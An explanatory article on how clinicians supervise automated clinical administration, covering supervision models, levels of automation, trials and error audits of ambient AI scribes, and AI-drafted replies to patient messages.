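# Automated clinical administration and how clinicians supervise the software and robots that do it

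## The tasks machines have taken over and the four ways clinicians supervise them

Automated clinical administration is the use of software and machines for the routine work around a patient's care, such as writing up a visit, answering messages, choosing billing codes, asking an insurer to approve a treatment and booking the next appointment. Hospitals and clinics also use them for parts of the care itself, such as renewing a prescription, adjusting a dose or reading a scan. In most of these uses, the safeguard is a clinician, meaning anyone licensed to give care, including doctors, nurses, pharmacists and advanced practice providers such as nurse practitioners.

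AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, describes clinicians shifting from making decisions to reviewing AI output as the "final filter". It warns that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers. How much that matters depends on the task and on whether the clinician sees the machine's work before it takes effect, some time afterwards, or only once something has gone wrong.

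### Administrative and clinical tasks

Administrative tasks record or arrange care, and they include handling notes, messages, codes, insurance requests and schedules. Clinical tasks determine what is wrong with a patient or change the treatment, and they include renewing and dosing drugs, reading tests and operating. The *Digital Health Policy Navigator*, an online guide from the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, explains how American law separates the two. Congress excluded software for the administrative support of a health care facility from the definition of a medical device, including software for billing, appointment schedules, admissions, inventory, benefits eligibility and laboratory workflow. Makers of such software do not have to meet the requirements for devices. A single laboratory program can have both device and non-device functions. Storing and displaying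 a patient's potassium result is not a device function, but analysing data from a medical device to flag a value as out of range is.

The distinction is a much weaker guide to harm, because later care relies on the paperwork. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy London man in his mid-twenties who was invited to a diabetic eye screening though he did not have diabetes. His medical record contained a summary by Annie, a tool that helps general practices process incoming documents. He had gone to hospital with tonsillitis around that time, but the summary omitted this and listed chest pain, probable angina, type 2 diabetes and a set of drugs with doses, all under the letterhead of a "Health Hospital" in "Health City". Content that an AI system invents like this is called a hallucination. According to a health service representative,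 a staff member had noticed the mistake and begun correcting it, but got distracted and saved the original version. Although no clinician had diagnosed diabetes, the entry in the record was apparently enough to trigger the invitation. The error surfaced only when a nurse questioned it at a routine blood test.

Missing text can do similar damage. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes a summary that omitted a consultant's instruction to seek a repeat prescription for migraine medication. The summary is administrative, but a patient who relies on it may go without the drug. Prior authorization, the insurer's approval that some treatments need before they go ahead, is also administrative, but a badly completed form can delay treatment.

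In a 2026 poll of 4,039 adults for Healthwatch, England's patient watchdog, 45% were comfortable with an AI system recording, transcribing and summarising a consultation, but fewer (37%) were comfortable with one writing the letter afterwards (*What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?*). Healthwatch also heard from patients who noticed errors that the professional had missed, and it warns that such errors may stay in the record if the patient misses them too. It does not know whether notes that clinicians write themselves contain more errors or fewer.

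### Rules, predictions, drafts and agents

The technology matters as well as the task, since different kinds of software go wrong in different ways.

The oldest kind of program follows fixed rules. Someone writes a rule, such as "if the dose exceeds this limit, show a warning," and the program applies it the same way every time. A pharmacist can read the rule, see why it triggered the warning, and override the warning. Such a program fails on cases its author did not foresee, and it also shows many irrelevant warnings.

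Machine-learned prediction uses patterns that a program finds in past patients' records instead of a written rule. The output is usually a score, such as the chance that an inpatient will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital chooses the score at which staff get an alert. A lower threshold misses fewer patients but causes more false alarms. The nurse who receives the alert often cannot tell why the score was high.

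Language models draft text. The best-known medical example is the ambient AI scribe, which writes the clinical note from the conversation during a visit. Reviewers cannot spot errors by style, because a language model's wrong sentences read as smoothly as its right ones. Omissions are even harder to catch, because nothing on the page shows where an instruction is missing.

Agents carry out a job in several steps. The review *Clinical AI agents* (Ardic, 2026) says they differ from ordinary decision support because they plan toward a goal, use other software as tools, and adapt to intermediate results. An agent that moves an appointment might phone the patient, search the clinic's calendar, book a slot and enter the change in the electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds a patient's notes, results, orders and messages. If it identifies the wrong patient at the start, it can carry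 out every later step correctly and still change the wrong person's appointment. Becker's Hospital Review, a trade publication, reported early in 2026 that most hospital agents did administrative work. At Intermountain Health, a 33-hospital system based in Salt Lake City, agents cancelled, rescheduled and confirmed appointments. An executive at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago said that high-stakes clinical use was still in "the first inning". In November, Ardic's review still found relatively little prospective testing of clinical agents in routine care.

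Real products mix these kinds. A prescription renewal service could use fixed rules to exclude risky drugs and a language model to talk to the patient, so whoever supervises it has to watch for failures in both.

### Four kinds of supervision

Under approval before release, a clinician must accept each output before it takes effect. Ambient scribes in England's health service work this way. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* (2026) tells staff to check a note or letter for accuracy before adding it to the record, and makes them responsible for ensuring the record remains correct. Checking every output takes up some of the clinician's time that the tool was meant to save.

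In sampled review, the machine acts and a clinician checks a share of the cases afterwards. Software might renew routine blood pressure prescriptions overnight, and a pharmacist might check a random 5% of them in the morning. If 20 renewals in a batch of 10,000 are wrong, the sample will contain one of them on average, and there is about a 36% chance (0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times) that it contains none. Sampling can show over months whether the error rate is drifting, but it gives little protection to an individual patient who gets the wrong pills.

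In escalation, the machine passes a case to a clinician when a rule requires it or when the machine is uncertain. *Explainability and Human Oversight for AI-Generated Exercise Guidance in Digital Healthcare*, a review of software that recommends exercises to patients, proposes that services define three responses in advance: release the advice with standard safeguards, hold it until a professional confirms it, or escalate or refer the patient. Clinicians can then spend their time on the difficult cases, but they don't see mistakes that fail to trigger escalation, such as those the machine makes with high confidence.

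In standby takeover, a clinician watches a running machine and steps in when it fails. The machine is typically a closed-loop device, which measures a patient's state and adjusts treatment without a new instruction each time. Some closed-loop anaesthetic systems measure the patient's brain waves and adjust the flow of a sedative to hold a chosen depth of unconsciousness. An anaesthetist stands by and may have only seconds to take manual control.

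Much of the literature instead uses the phrases "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", and the second has more than one meaning. In *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, it means that the software acts without prior review, staff look at selected actions later, and cases that meet preset criteria go to a person. That combines sampled review with escalation. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the wider field, uses the phrase for a person who monitors the system and may intervene, which is closer to standby takeover. A hospital that promises a human on the loop could therefore mean an anaesthetist watching at the bedside or an auditor checking selected actions days later.

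### Levels of automation

Engineers had a finer instrument for this long before language models. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, started from the observation that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. They divided any task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each of these to a different degree. For the degree of automation they used a ten-point scale, which grew out of Sheridan's earlier work on the remote control of undersea vehicles:

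1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and acts alone.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto before it acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for that.
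10. It decides and acts with no regard to the person.

Approval before release is level 5. Sampled review is level 7, or higher if nobody is told about the unsampled cases. Escalation has no single level, because the same software may operate at level 8 or 9 on easy cases and at level 4 or below on those it hands over.

The division into functions is as useful as the scale. A sepsis score automates gathering and analysis almost completely and leaves the decision and the treatment to people. A closed-loop anaesthetic device automates all four functions. A scribe automates more than the required clinician approval suggests, because it selects which parts of the conversation to keep. A clinician who reads only the finished note is checking that selection without seeing the material it came from. Parasuraman and his co-authors advised designers to judge a proposed level of automation first by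 its effects on the person (workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill), then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong outcome.

### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about chemical plants and flight decks, explains why those effects on the person should come first. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, observed that designers who consider the operator unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the rest, which is mostly monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

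People are bad at monitoring. Bainbridge cites laboratory research on vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms can be used instead, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem either, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

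Taking over from a machine is also hard, because skills fade without use and the operator lacks a current picture of the process. An expert who has spent years watching a machine may have become a beginner again, yet handling a failure takes more skill than routine operation. An emergency also leaves no time to catch up on the state of the process, whereas Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. The first generation of supervisors could rely on skills from their years of manual work, but later generations will not have done that work. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

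If the plant installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good basis for judging whether a given decision is right. Bainbridge calls judging those decisions an impossible task.

The argument applies to some kinds of clinical supervision better than others. It fits standby takeover almost exactly. A doctor who approves a scribe's note is in a better position, because she was in the room an hour earlier and can compare the note with what she remembers. Supervision becomes the impossible task again when the software uses more information than the clinician can take in, as a risk score built from hundreds of measurements does. Signing the fortieth note of the day has much in common with filling in the operator's log.

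The resulting error is usually called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what the machine failed to flag. For example, a doctor might sign a note containing an invented diagnosis, or a radiologist might pass over a tumour because the software marked nothing. AHRQ links automation bias especially to time pressure and heavy workload, and uses a separate term, automation complacency, for poor monitoring of systems that seldom fail. It also points out that hospitals often bring in AI tools to reduce clinicians' workload, but clinicians may have to check less carefully to get that benefit.

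### How widely hospitals and doctors use these tools

The best figures by task come from the United States. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 81% of hospitals used AI of some kind, based on answers from 2,203 hospitals between April and October 2025. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), from January and February, found that 72% of physicians had brought at least one AI tool into their work. Its summary puts use at over 80%, but that figure includes the 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered.

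| Task | Type | US hospitals, 2025 | US physicians, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit notes | Administrative | 73% (ambient scribes) | 28% (notes, charts or billing codes) |
| Predicting inpatients' risks | Clinical | 70% | no figure |
| Reading medical images | Clinical | 55% | 17% (any assistive diagnosis) |
| Scheduling | Administrative | 53% | no figure |
| Billing procedures | Administrative | 53% | no figure |
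| Suggesting billing codes | Administrative | 45% | within the 28% above |
| Messages to patients | Administrative | 42% | 19% (draft replies) |
| Recommending treatments | Clinical | 41% | no figure |
| Prior authorization requests | Administrative | 30% | no figure |

The columns differ so much partly because a hospital can answer yes when only some of its doctors use a tool. Comparisons between years are even less reliable. Richwine and colleagues found that 57% of hospitals used predictive AI built into the EHR, down from 71% in the previous year's survey. The newer analysis counts "don't know" as non-use, while the older one left such answers out, so the drop is unlikely to mean that a fifth of the hospitals using these models stopped.

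There are fewer figures for other countries and other tasks. *Clinicians are using AI scribes, but what happens to your medical data?* (Cullen, 2026) cites a report by the campaign group Digital Rights Watch that more than 40% of Australian doctors use scribes. Even the American hospital survey has no figures for prescription renewals, dispensing machines, closed-loop devices or robots, because its list of sixteen uses does not include them.

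## Visit notes written by software that listens

The ambient AI scribe is the most widely adopted tool in the American hospital survey, and its safety depends on clinicians approving each note before it is released. The measured time savings are smaller than early reports suggested, and the error rates depend heavily on who counts the errors.

### From conversation to record

*Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* describes how clinicians use DAX Copilot, a common product. The clinician asks everyone present for consent, presses a record button in the health record's phone app, and conducts the visit hands-free. After she stops recording, the software usually drafts the full note, or parts such as the history and the plan, in under a minute.

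Speech recognition software turns the sound of a visit into a transcript, and a language model condenses the transcript into a note under the usual medical headings. Singapore General Hospital built its own scribe, Note Buddy, this way. According to *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, Note Buddy marks the speaker and language of each word, because a visit there may mix several languages. OpenAI's GPT-4o then writes the note from the mixed-language transcript without translating it first.

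Both steps introduce errors. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, clinicians who used a scribe in Dutch report that it turned pantoprazole, a drug against stomach acid, into *plantenzorg* (plant care), and nebivolol, a blood pressure drug, into a statement that the patient reported no fun. Those errors are easy to notice, but others are more plausible in a medical note. The same clinicians found the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a cardiology draft after a patient had described their history of cancer. In TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, Rebecca Andrews, a physician at UConn Health, recalls that a scribe recorded a patient as a vegetarian after she said she guessed she could try to eat more meat for protein.

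A scribe that works from sound alone cannot detect a patient's limp or an examination that the doctor carries out in silence. Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, gave a scribe video as well as sound in simulated medication histories. The scribe omitted only 10 of 2,160 details but got another 36 wrong, including a prawn allergy that it recorded as no known allergies.

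Notes from visits with an interpreter are harder to check. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two products on simulated visits containing 20 interpreter errors, and the products carried 11 and 12 of them into the note. Ten of the errors were in interpreting what the patient said. One product kept eight of those and the other kept all ten. A clinician who doesn't speak the patient's language heard the same mistranslation, so she can't catch it by comparing the note with her memory of the visit.

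The clinician then edits the draft, which can greatly reduce errors. *For the record*, a review of scribes in dentistry and other care, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% when people reviewed notes made by speech recognition. In simulations, editing took clinicians an average of 4.5 minutes per draft.

Once the clinician signs the note, it becomes a source for everyone who treats the patient later. *AI Scribe Safety* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) describes how an error could then spread. If the draft omitted breathlessness, the next doctor may not know that the patient mentioned it. A wrong dose can pass into the next medication list, and a later clinician may follow a plan without knowing the reason for it. Clinicians spread errors by copying old text forward long before scribes arrived, but now another AI tool may also summarise the faulty note. Sorin and Klang's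 cases are hypothetical, and they call for studies that track notes after signing. The London man's invitation to a diabetic eye screening shows that errors can spread through records this way, although his case began with a document summary and not a scribe.

### Time saved and exhaustion

Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians at UCLA to DAX Copilot, to a rival product called Nabla, or to their usual way of writing notes. The trial ran for two months from November 2024. Nabla users cut their time spent on notes by 9.5% compared with the usual-care group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). The difference for DAX was 1.7%, which was not statistically significant.

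These effects are small when measured in seconds. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, Nabla users' time per note fell by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. But physicians without a scribe also got 18 seconds faster, so without a control group, Nabla's effect would have looked nearly twice as large as it was. Physicians used their assigned scribe in only about three visits in ten, which probably reduced the measured effect.

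*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) details a University of Wisconsin trial with a different design. All 66 clinicians were due to receive a scribe made by Abridge, but their start times were randomized. This let the researchers compare periods with and without the scribe while allowing for changes over time. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that clinicians spent 0.36 fewer hours (about 22 minutes) a day on notes with the scribe. Work outside working hours also seemed to fall by half an hour a day, but that drop shrank to 0.19 hours and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers removed the most extreme 3% of observations. The saving in note time held up in a similar check.

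The effect on how clinicians felt was clearer. On a five-point scale of exhaustion and disengagement, Wisconsin scores fell by 0.44, and the share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. At UCLA, burnout scores improved with both products, including DAX, which had saved no measurable time. These were secondary results, and Lukac and colleagues want larger trials to confirm them. Clinicians knew whether software was writing their notes, so enthusiasm for the tool may explain part of the improvement. Typing less during a visit may also be a relief, even if the working day is no shorter.

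*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026), a larger observational study, compared 1,809 clinicians who received a scribe at five US academic health systems with 6,772 who did not. For every eight hours of scheduled patient care, clinicians with a scribe spent 16 minutes less on documentation (about 10%) and 13 minutes less in the EHR overall, relative to the change among those without one. They also saw about one more patient every two weeks. Work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly.

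Clinicians at four of the five systems chose whether to take the scribe, so the groups may have differed in ways that the calculation did not account for. The same problem affects the larger saving of 27 minutes among clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits. Frequent use may produce the larger saving, or clinicians whose work suits the tool may use it more often. Only 32% of users reached that level, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*. In the same account, Rebecca Mishuris, the study's senior author, doubts that such modest savings fully explain the falls in burnout found in earlier studies.

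*Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found a much larger saving in simulated primary care visits, where a scribe cut documentation time by 69.1%. In practice, clinicians use the scribe for only some visits, and many already have shortcuts. In the Wisconsin trial, 56 of the 66 clinicians had been writing their notes from templates. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a meta-analysis of 14 studies that found a moderate reduction in documentation workload, but the studies' results varied widely and their quality was generally low.

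The time saved also depends on what the software replaces. A retrospective study, *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, found that emergency physicians spent 72.6 seconds less per patient on documentation when they used an AI scribe, a 28% reduction. But a review, *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, cites a study of 710 emergency visits in which physicians spent more time in the notes with AI than with a human scribe. Hospitals may still prefer the software because it is cheaper. As Wisconsin expanded its use of the software, the number of clinicians with a remote human scribe fell from 250 to 35, and costs fell by $4.4 million. Part of such a saving may come from physicians doing work that scribes used to do.

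Studies also disagree on whether the notes get longer or shorter. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) summarises a study that found modestly faster documentation and longer notes, while the emergency medicine review cites one that found shorter notes. A longer note gives the signer and every later reader more to check, but a shorter one may be efficient or may have lost information.

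### Errors and edits

Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked physicians at UC Davis Health to grade drafts from their own visits during a pilot in the summer of 2024. The physicians graded 356 notes:

| Type of error | Share of notes |
|---|---|
| Omission of something the physician would have included | 18% |
| Hallucination | 11.5% |
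| Something said at the visit that the scribe wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person | 9.3% |
| Wording that might lead to unfair treatment | 1.1% |

The physicians also rated the harm each error might do if uncorrected, from 0 to 5. Most errors were mild or moderate, but 19 notes (5.3%) contained an error rated 4 or 5, such as a false statement that the patient had diabetes, an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, or the omission of a CT scan that the clinician had discussed. If the graded notes were typical, about 400 of the pilot's 7,545 drafts had an error that serious.

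Physicians graded the drafts a median of about four hours after the visit. They judged each draft against their own memory, so the count leaves out any omission the physician had also forgotten. The participants had volunteered early to try the tool, and most graded fewer notes than the researchers had asked for.

For 960 notes, the vendor supplied figures on editing. Physicians changed 9% of the words in the median note, though individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. They left 14.9% of the notes exactly as the software had written them. Light editing may reflect good drafts rather than carelessness, since the physicians had found nothing wrong with about two thirds of the drafts they graded. Someone who rewrites half a note may just dislike its style. The study does not match the editing figures to the serious errors, so it does not show how many of those errors reached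 the record.

This ambiguity matters because hospitals and vendors both want to use edits for monitoring. Taylor and colleagues suggest that a change in the share of unedited notes could reveal a change in physicians' vigilance. HealthDay's *Trump And Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards For AI Healthcare Tools* (2026) reports that Abridge told KFF Health News it monitors clinicians' edits for information about note quality. But a decline in edits alone does not show whether the drafts have improved or physicians have stopped reading closely. In Healthcare Innovation's *Providence Continues to Measure Impact of Ambient AI on Its Clinicians*, a researcher at Providence, a US health system, favourably interpreted a steady decline in the time clinicians spent reviewing notes after hours. She suspected that the tool had become part of their routine.

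The Veterans Health Administration tested 11 AI scribe products against 18 human note-takers, using the same recordings of five standardised visits, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The human notes scored higher in all five cases. The largest gap was for a visit about back pain, where the human notes scored 43.8 out of 50 and the software's scored 20.3, according to HealthDay's *ACP* (2026). The software fell furthest behind on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness.

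Some of the recordings were deliberately difficult, with background noise, face masks or speakers whose first language was not English. The human note-takers also worked from recordings, with no patients waiting, so they may have written better notes than they would in an ordinary clinic. The result is good evidence that the drafts need editing, but weaker evidence of how good scribe notes are after a clinician has edited them.

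More recent products still make serious mistakes. For *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026, and obtained 565 notes. An AI model searched the notes for possible errors. Two models from different developers then tried to refute each important one, and a third settled disagreements. This left 618 findings, some of them duplicates, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one.

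Many of the errors were specific and plausible. Two products recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Another note halved a dose of paracetamol. A clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately withdrew the suggestion, but two products recorded the splint as applied. When a patient's name was inaudible, one product filled in "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy.

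Some of these errors would be rarer in a real clinic, because the products had no patient record to consult. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the rate to 24.8%. The consultations used actors or scripts, and the researchers sell evaluation tools. Two clinicians each checked a small sample of the findings. The first, who co-wrote the study, upheld 20 of 21, and the second upheld 12 of 12.

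### How the reviewer's instruction changes the error rate

The reviewing models in that audit had a strict instruction to reject a candidate error if there was any defensible reason to. To test how much this mattered, Fox and colleagues gave one of the models a more lenient instruction, which was to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if the point was minor or arguable. They used 115 of the notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, and left the notes, transcripts and model settings unchanged. The share of candidates the model accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%.

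| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidate errors accepted | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Second model | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models, with a tiebreak | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| First model | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

About a quarter of these notes contain an error under a strict standard for what counts as one, and nearly all do under a lenient standard, so a vendor and a critic could truthfully report very different rates. Text placed under the wrong heading illustrates the difference. Reviewers given the strict instruction accepted only 4.3% of these candidate errors, since a misplaced sentence is still true and therefore defensible. The lenient reviewer accepted 88.5%, because someone would want to move the text.

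Fox and colleagues do not claim that either rate is correct. They also showed their two clinicians 13 candidates that the strict reviewers had rated important but rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be genuine errors. This suggests that doctors' standard is closer to the lenient one. It may also mean that people asked to check a suspected error tend to agree with it, since the two clinicians rejected only one of the 46 items they saw.

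The effect makes error rates from different studies nearly impossible to compare directly. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro and colleagues, 2025), medical residents read scripted visits aloud to two scribes and then looked for errors in the 44 drafts. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's, but only 23.1% of the errors in the August 2026 audit. Scribes may have improved in between, but the strict reviewers also accepted suspected omissions only a quarter as often as suspected fabrications, and a reviewer can always argue that a missing fact did not need to be in the note.

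Studies also differ in whether they count errors by sentence or by note. Fox and colleagues cite an annotation project by another vendor in which doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes. That rate can't be compared directly with the 11.5% of notes at UC Davis, because each note contains many sentences. If a note had 50 sentences and the errors fell independently, about half of all notes would contain at least one hallucination. Errors probably cluster, which would make the share lower.

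Quality scores have a similar weakness. The veterans' study used a modified version of the PDQI-9 rating scale. When other researchers had emergency department notes rated twice on the original scale, the two sets of scores correlated at just 0.07, so the scores depended more on the rater than on the note. The veterans' study had 30 raters, which should average out some of that noise, and its largest gap was more than 20 points.

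This is a practical problem for hospitals choosing a product. NHS England tells organisations to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions, but Fox and colleagues found no agreed standard for calculating one. The rate is of little use unless the supplier also discloses what its reviewers counted as an error. It may also soon be out of date. Afshar and Baumann warn that vendors can update a scribe without notice, so the product may behave differently in week 15 of a trial than it did in week 2.

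### Why omissions escape review

Biro and colleagues explain the difficulty in terms of memory. A clinician can spot an invented drug by recognising that something on the page is wrong, but to spot a missing one she has to recall it from the visit. If she reviews her notes at the end of a clinic, she must also keep each patient's details apart from those of everyone she has seen since.

To catch an omission, the clinician must remember the missing fact and decide whether it belonged in the note, since a good note leaves out most of a conversation. When the patient mentions a supplement and the draft does not, the scribe may have made an error or a sensible cut, and a clinician who is content with the rest of the draft has little reason to consider which. Had she written the note herself, she would have decided whether to include the supplement. Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025), in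 *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, compared six products for primary care and found deleted words or omissions with every one, though they still rated all the notes good or excellent.

Some omissions never appear in an audit either. Paul Boyer, a psychotherapist at Kaiser Permanente in California, told KFF Health News that how manic patients speak matters more than what they say, and that the scribe has trouble detecting this. An auditor comparing the note with a transcript won't notice the omission, because the transcript also leaves out the patient's manner. Boyer was there, so he can add a description of it if he remembers.

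The argument from memory is persuasive, but there is little direct evidence for it. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion paper by Fox and colleagues, cites an experiment by Biro's group in which physicians reviewed drafts with planted errors and caught omissions about as often as plainly wrong statements. AI checkers did much worse on omissions, which most of them detected barely better than chance. So omissions may be no harder than other errors for physicians to catch when they are looking for faults in a study, but this is less certain for a tired physician at the end of a clinic. Omissions would still cause much of the harm if they are the most common error, as most of the human audits found.

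### Errors in notes that clinicians write themselves

Notes written by clinicians also contain errors, as defenders of scribes point out. In the companion paper, Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public research collections with transcripts of the same visits. All 98 had at least one material discrepancy. The average was 10.7 per note in the British collection and 7.1 in the American one. In the British notes, missing facts made up 56% of discrepancies across all grades. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* also describes omissions as particularly common in existing intensive care documentation.

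These counts have the same weakness as the counts for scribes. Comparing a note with the full transcript penalises a clinician for being brief, even though they may have left out a detail because they judged it irrelevant. Under the lenient instruction, the scribe notes in the August audit averaged 8.9 errors each, between the two averages for the human notes. But the researchers counted errors differently in the two sets, so this does not show that scribes and clinicians are equally accurate.

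Studies that put AI and human notes through the same test tend to favour the human notes. The veterans' comparison favoured them in every case. A scribe vendor's own study, which Fox and colleagues cite in their audit, found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. That study relied on a single yes-or-no question and, given the high rate in physicians' notes, may have counted some reasonable inferences as hallucinations. In the study of 710 emergency visits, AI notes scored about as well as those of human scribes for adults but worse for children. In an earlier pilot at Singapore General Hospital, Note Buddy's notes were judged comparable to clinicians' own.

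Most of these comparisons assess the software's drafts, but the patient's record contains the notes the clinician signs. Her edits may close the gap with human notes, or a fluent draft may lead her to accept omissions she would not have made herself. To find out, researchers would have to apply the same standard to signed notes that began as software drafts and signed notes that clinicians wrote themselves. The August audit included no clinician-written notes, and no clinician edited or signed the drafts.

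## Draft replies to patients' messages

Olsen (2026) reports in *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* that patients sent their clinicians 153% more messages through online portals in 2025 than in 2020. Office visits also rose, so the messages do not seem to be replacing appointments. In Connecticut Public's *Dartmouth study finds AI can help doctors sound more empathetic* (2026), Tim Burdick, a family physician at Dartmouth Health, describes getting about 500 messages a week and working until 9:30 in the evening to answer them.

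Many hospitals therefore have a language model draft the replies. Answering messages usually counts as administrative work, but a reply about a new symptom can determine whether a patient goes to an emergency department or waits a week.

### From message to draft

Most live trials have used software from Epic, an American maker of EHRs. When a message arrives, the EHR sends it to a language model along with instructions written by the vendor and selected parts of the patient's record. A draft then appears with the message in the clinician's inbox. She can send the draft as it is, edit it first, or write her own reply.

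The clinician approves a draft reply before it is sent, as with visit notes, but she is less able to check it. She has no recent conversation to compare it with, and she may read the software's answer before thinking of her own.

The quality of the drafts varies between systems. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026) compared Epic's drafts with those of two systems built at the Mayo Clinic, in which one model searches the record for relevant facts and a second writes the reply. The comparison used 51 messages chosen because they called for clinical judgement. Six clinicians, who did not know which system had written each draft, thought about 28% of Epic's drafts needed no editing, compared with about 70% of the in-house drafts. Epic's drafts also became less complete as the questions got harder, while the in-house drafts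 hardly did. But the raters agreed only weakly about which drafts were correct, and nobody timed any editing.

### Errors that physicians sent to patients in a simulation

Biro and colleagues, who also tested two scribes on scripted visits, published an experiment in 2025 on how well physicians check these drafts. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* and Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describe it. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 sites in the Baltimore-Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-written drafts, which they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained errors:

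- One misspelled the name of a drug.
- One gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's illness as a stomach bug, although the symptoms pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

On average, the 20 physicians missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. Each error was missed by at least 13 physicians, so none was much easier to catch than the others.

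Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least four more must have edited each draft but left the error in. Edits are therefore a poor sign of careful review, since a physician can improve a reply's wording without questioning its advice.

In a survey afterwards, 19 of the 20 physicians called the drafts helpful, 18 trusted them, and 15 thought they were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant. They also mention automation bias, which affects diagnosis too, and the difficulty of thinking of another explanation after seeing a plausible one.

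The experiment was small. If 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the true rate among similar physicians could be from about 40% to 85%. The patients were fictitious, so no one could be harmed and no physician knew the patient. Every message came with a draft, so the experiment didn't measure how many physicians would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing their own reply. Errors appeared in 22% of the drafts, which is probably more often than clinicians see in practice. If clinicians become more complacent as drafts become more reliable, rarer errors could be even harder for them to catch.

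### Use in practice

Clinic staff most often ignore the drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) tracked 75 healthcare professionals at a New York health system through EHR activity logs from October 2023 to August 2024 and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts. The rate rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital refined its instructions to the model. Physicians preferred shorter drafts, while support staff preferred warmer ones.

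According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, staff took a median of 331 seconds to respond when they started from a draft and 355 seconds when they started from scratch, a difference of 24 seconds, or about 7%. Staff chose when to use a draft, so some of the difference may be because they used drafts for easier messages.

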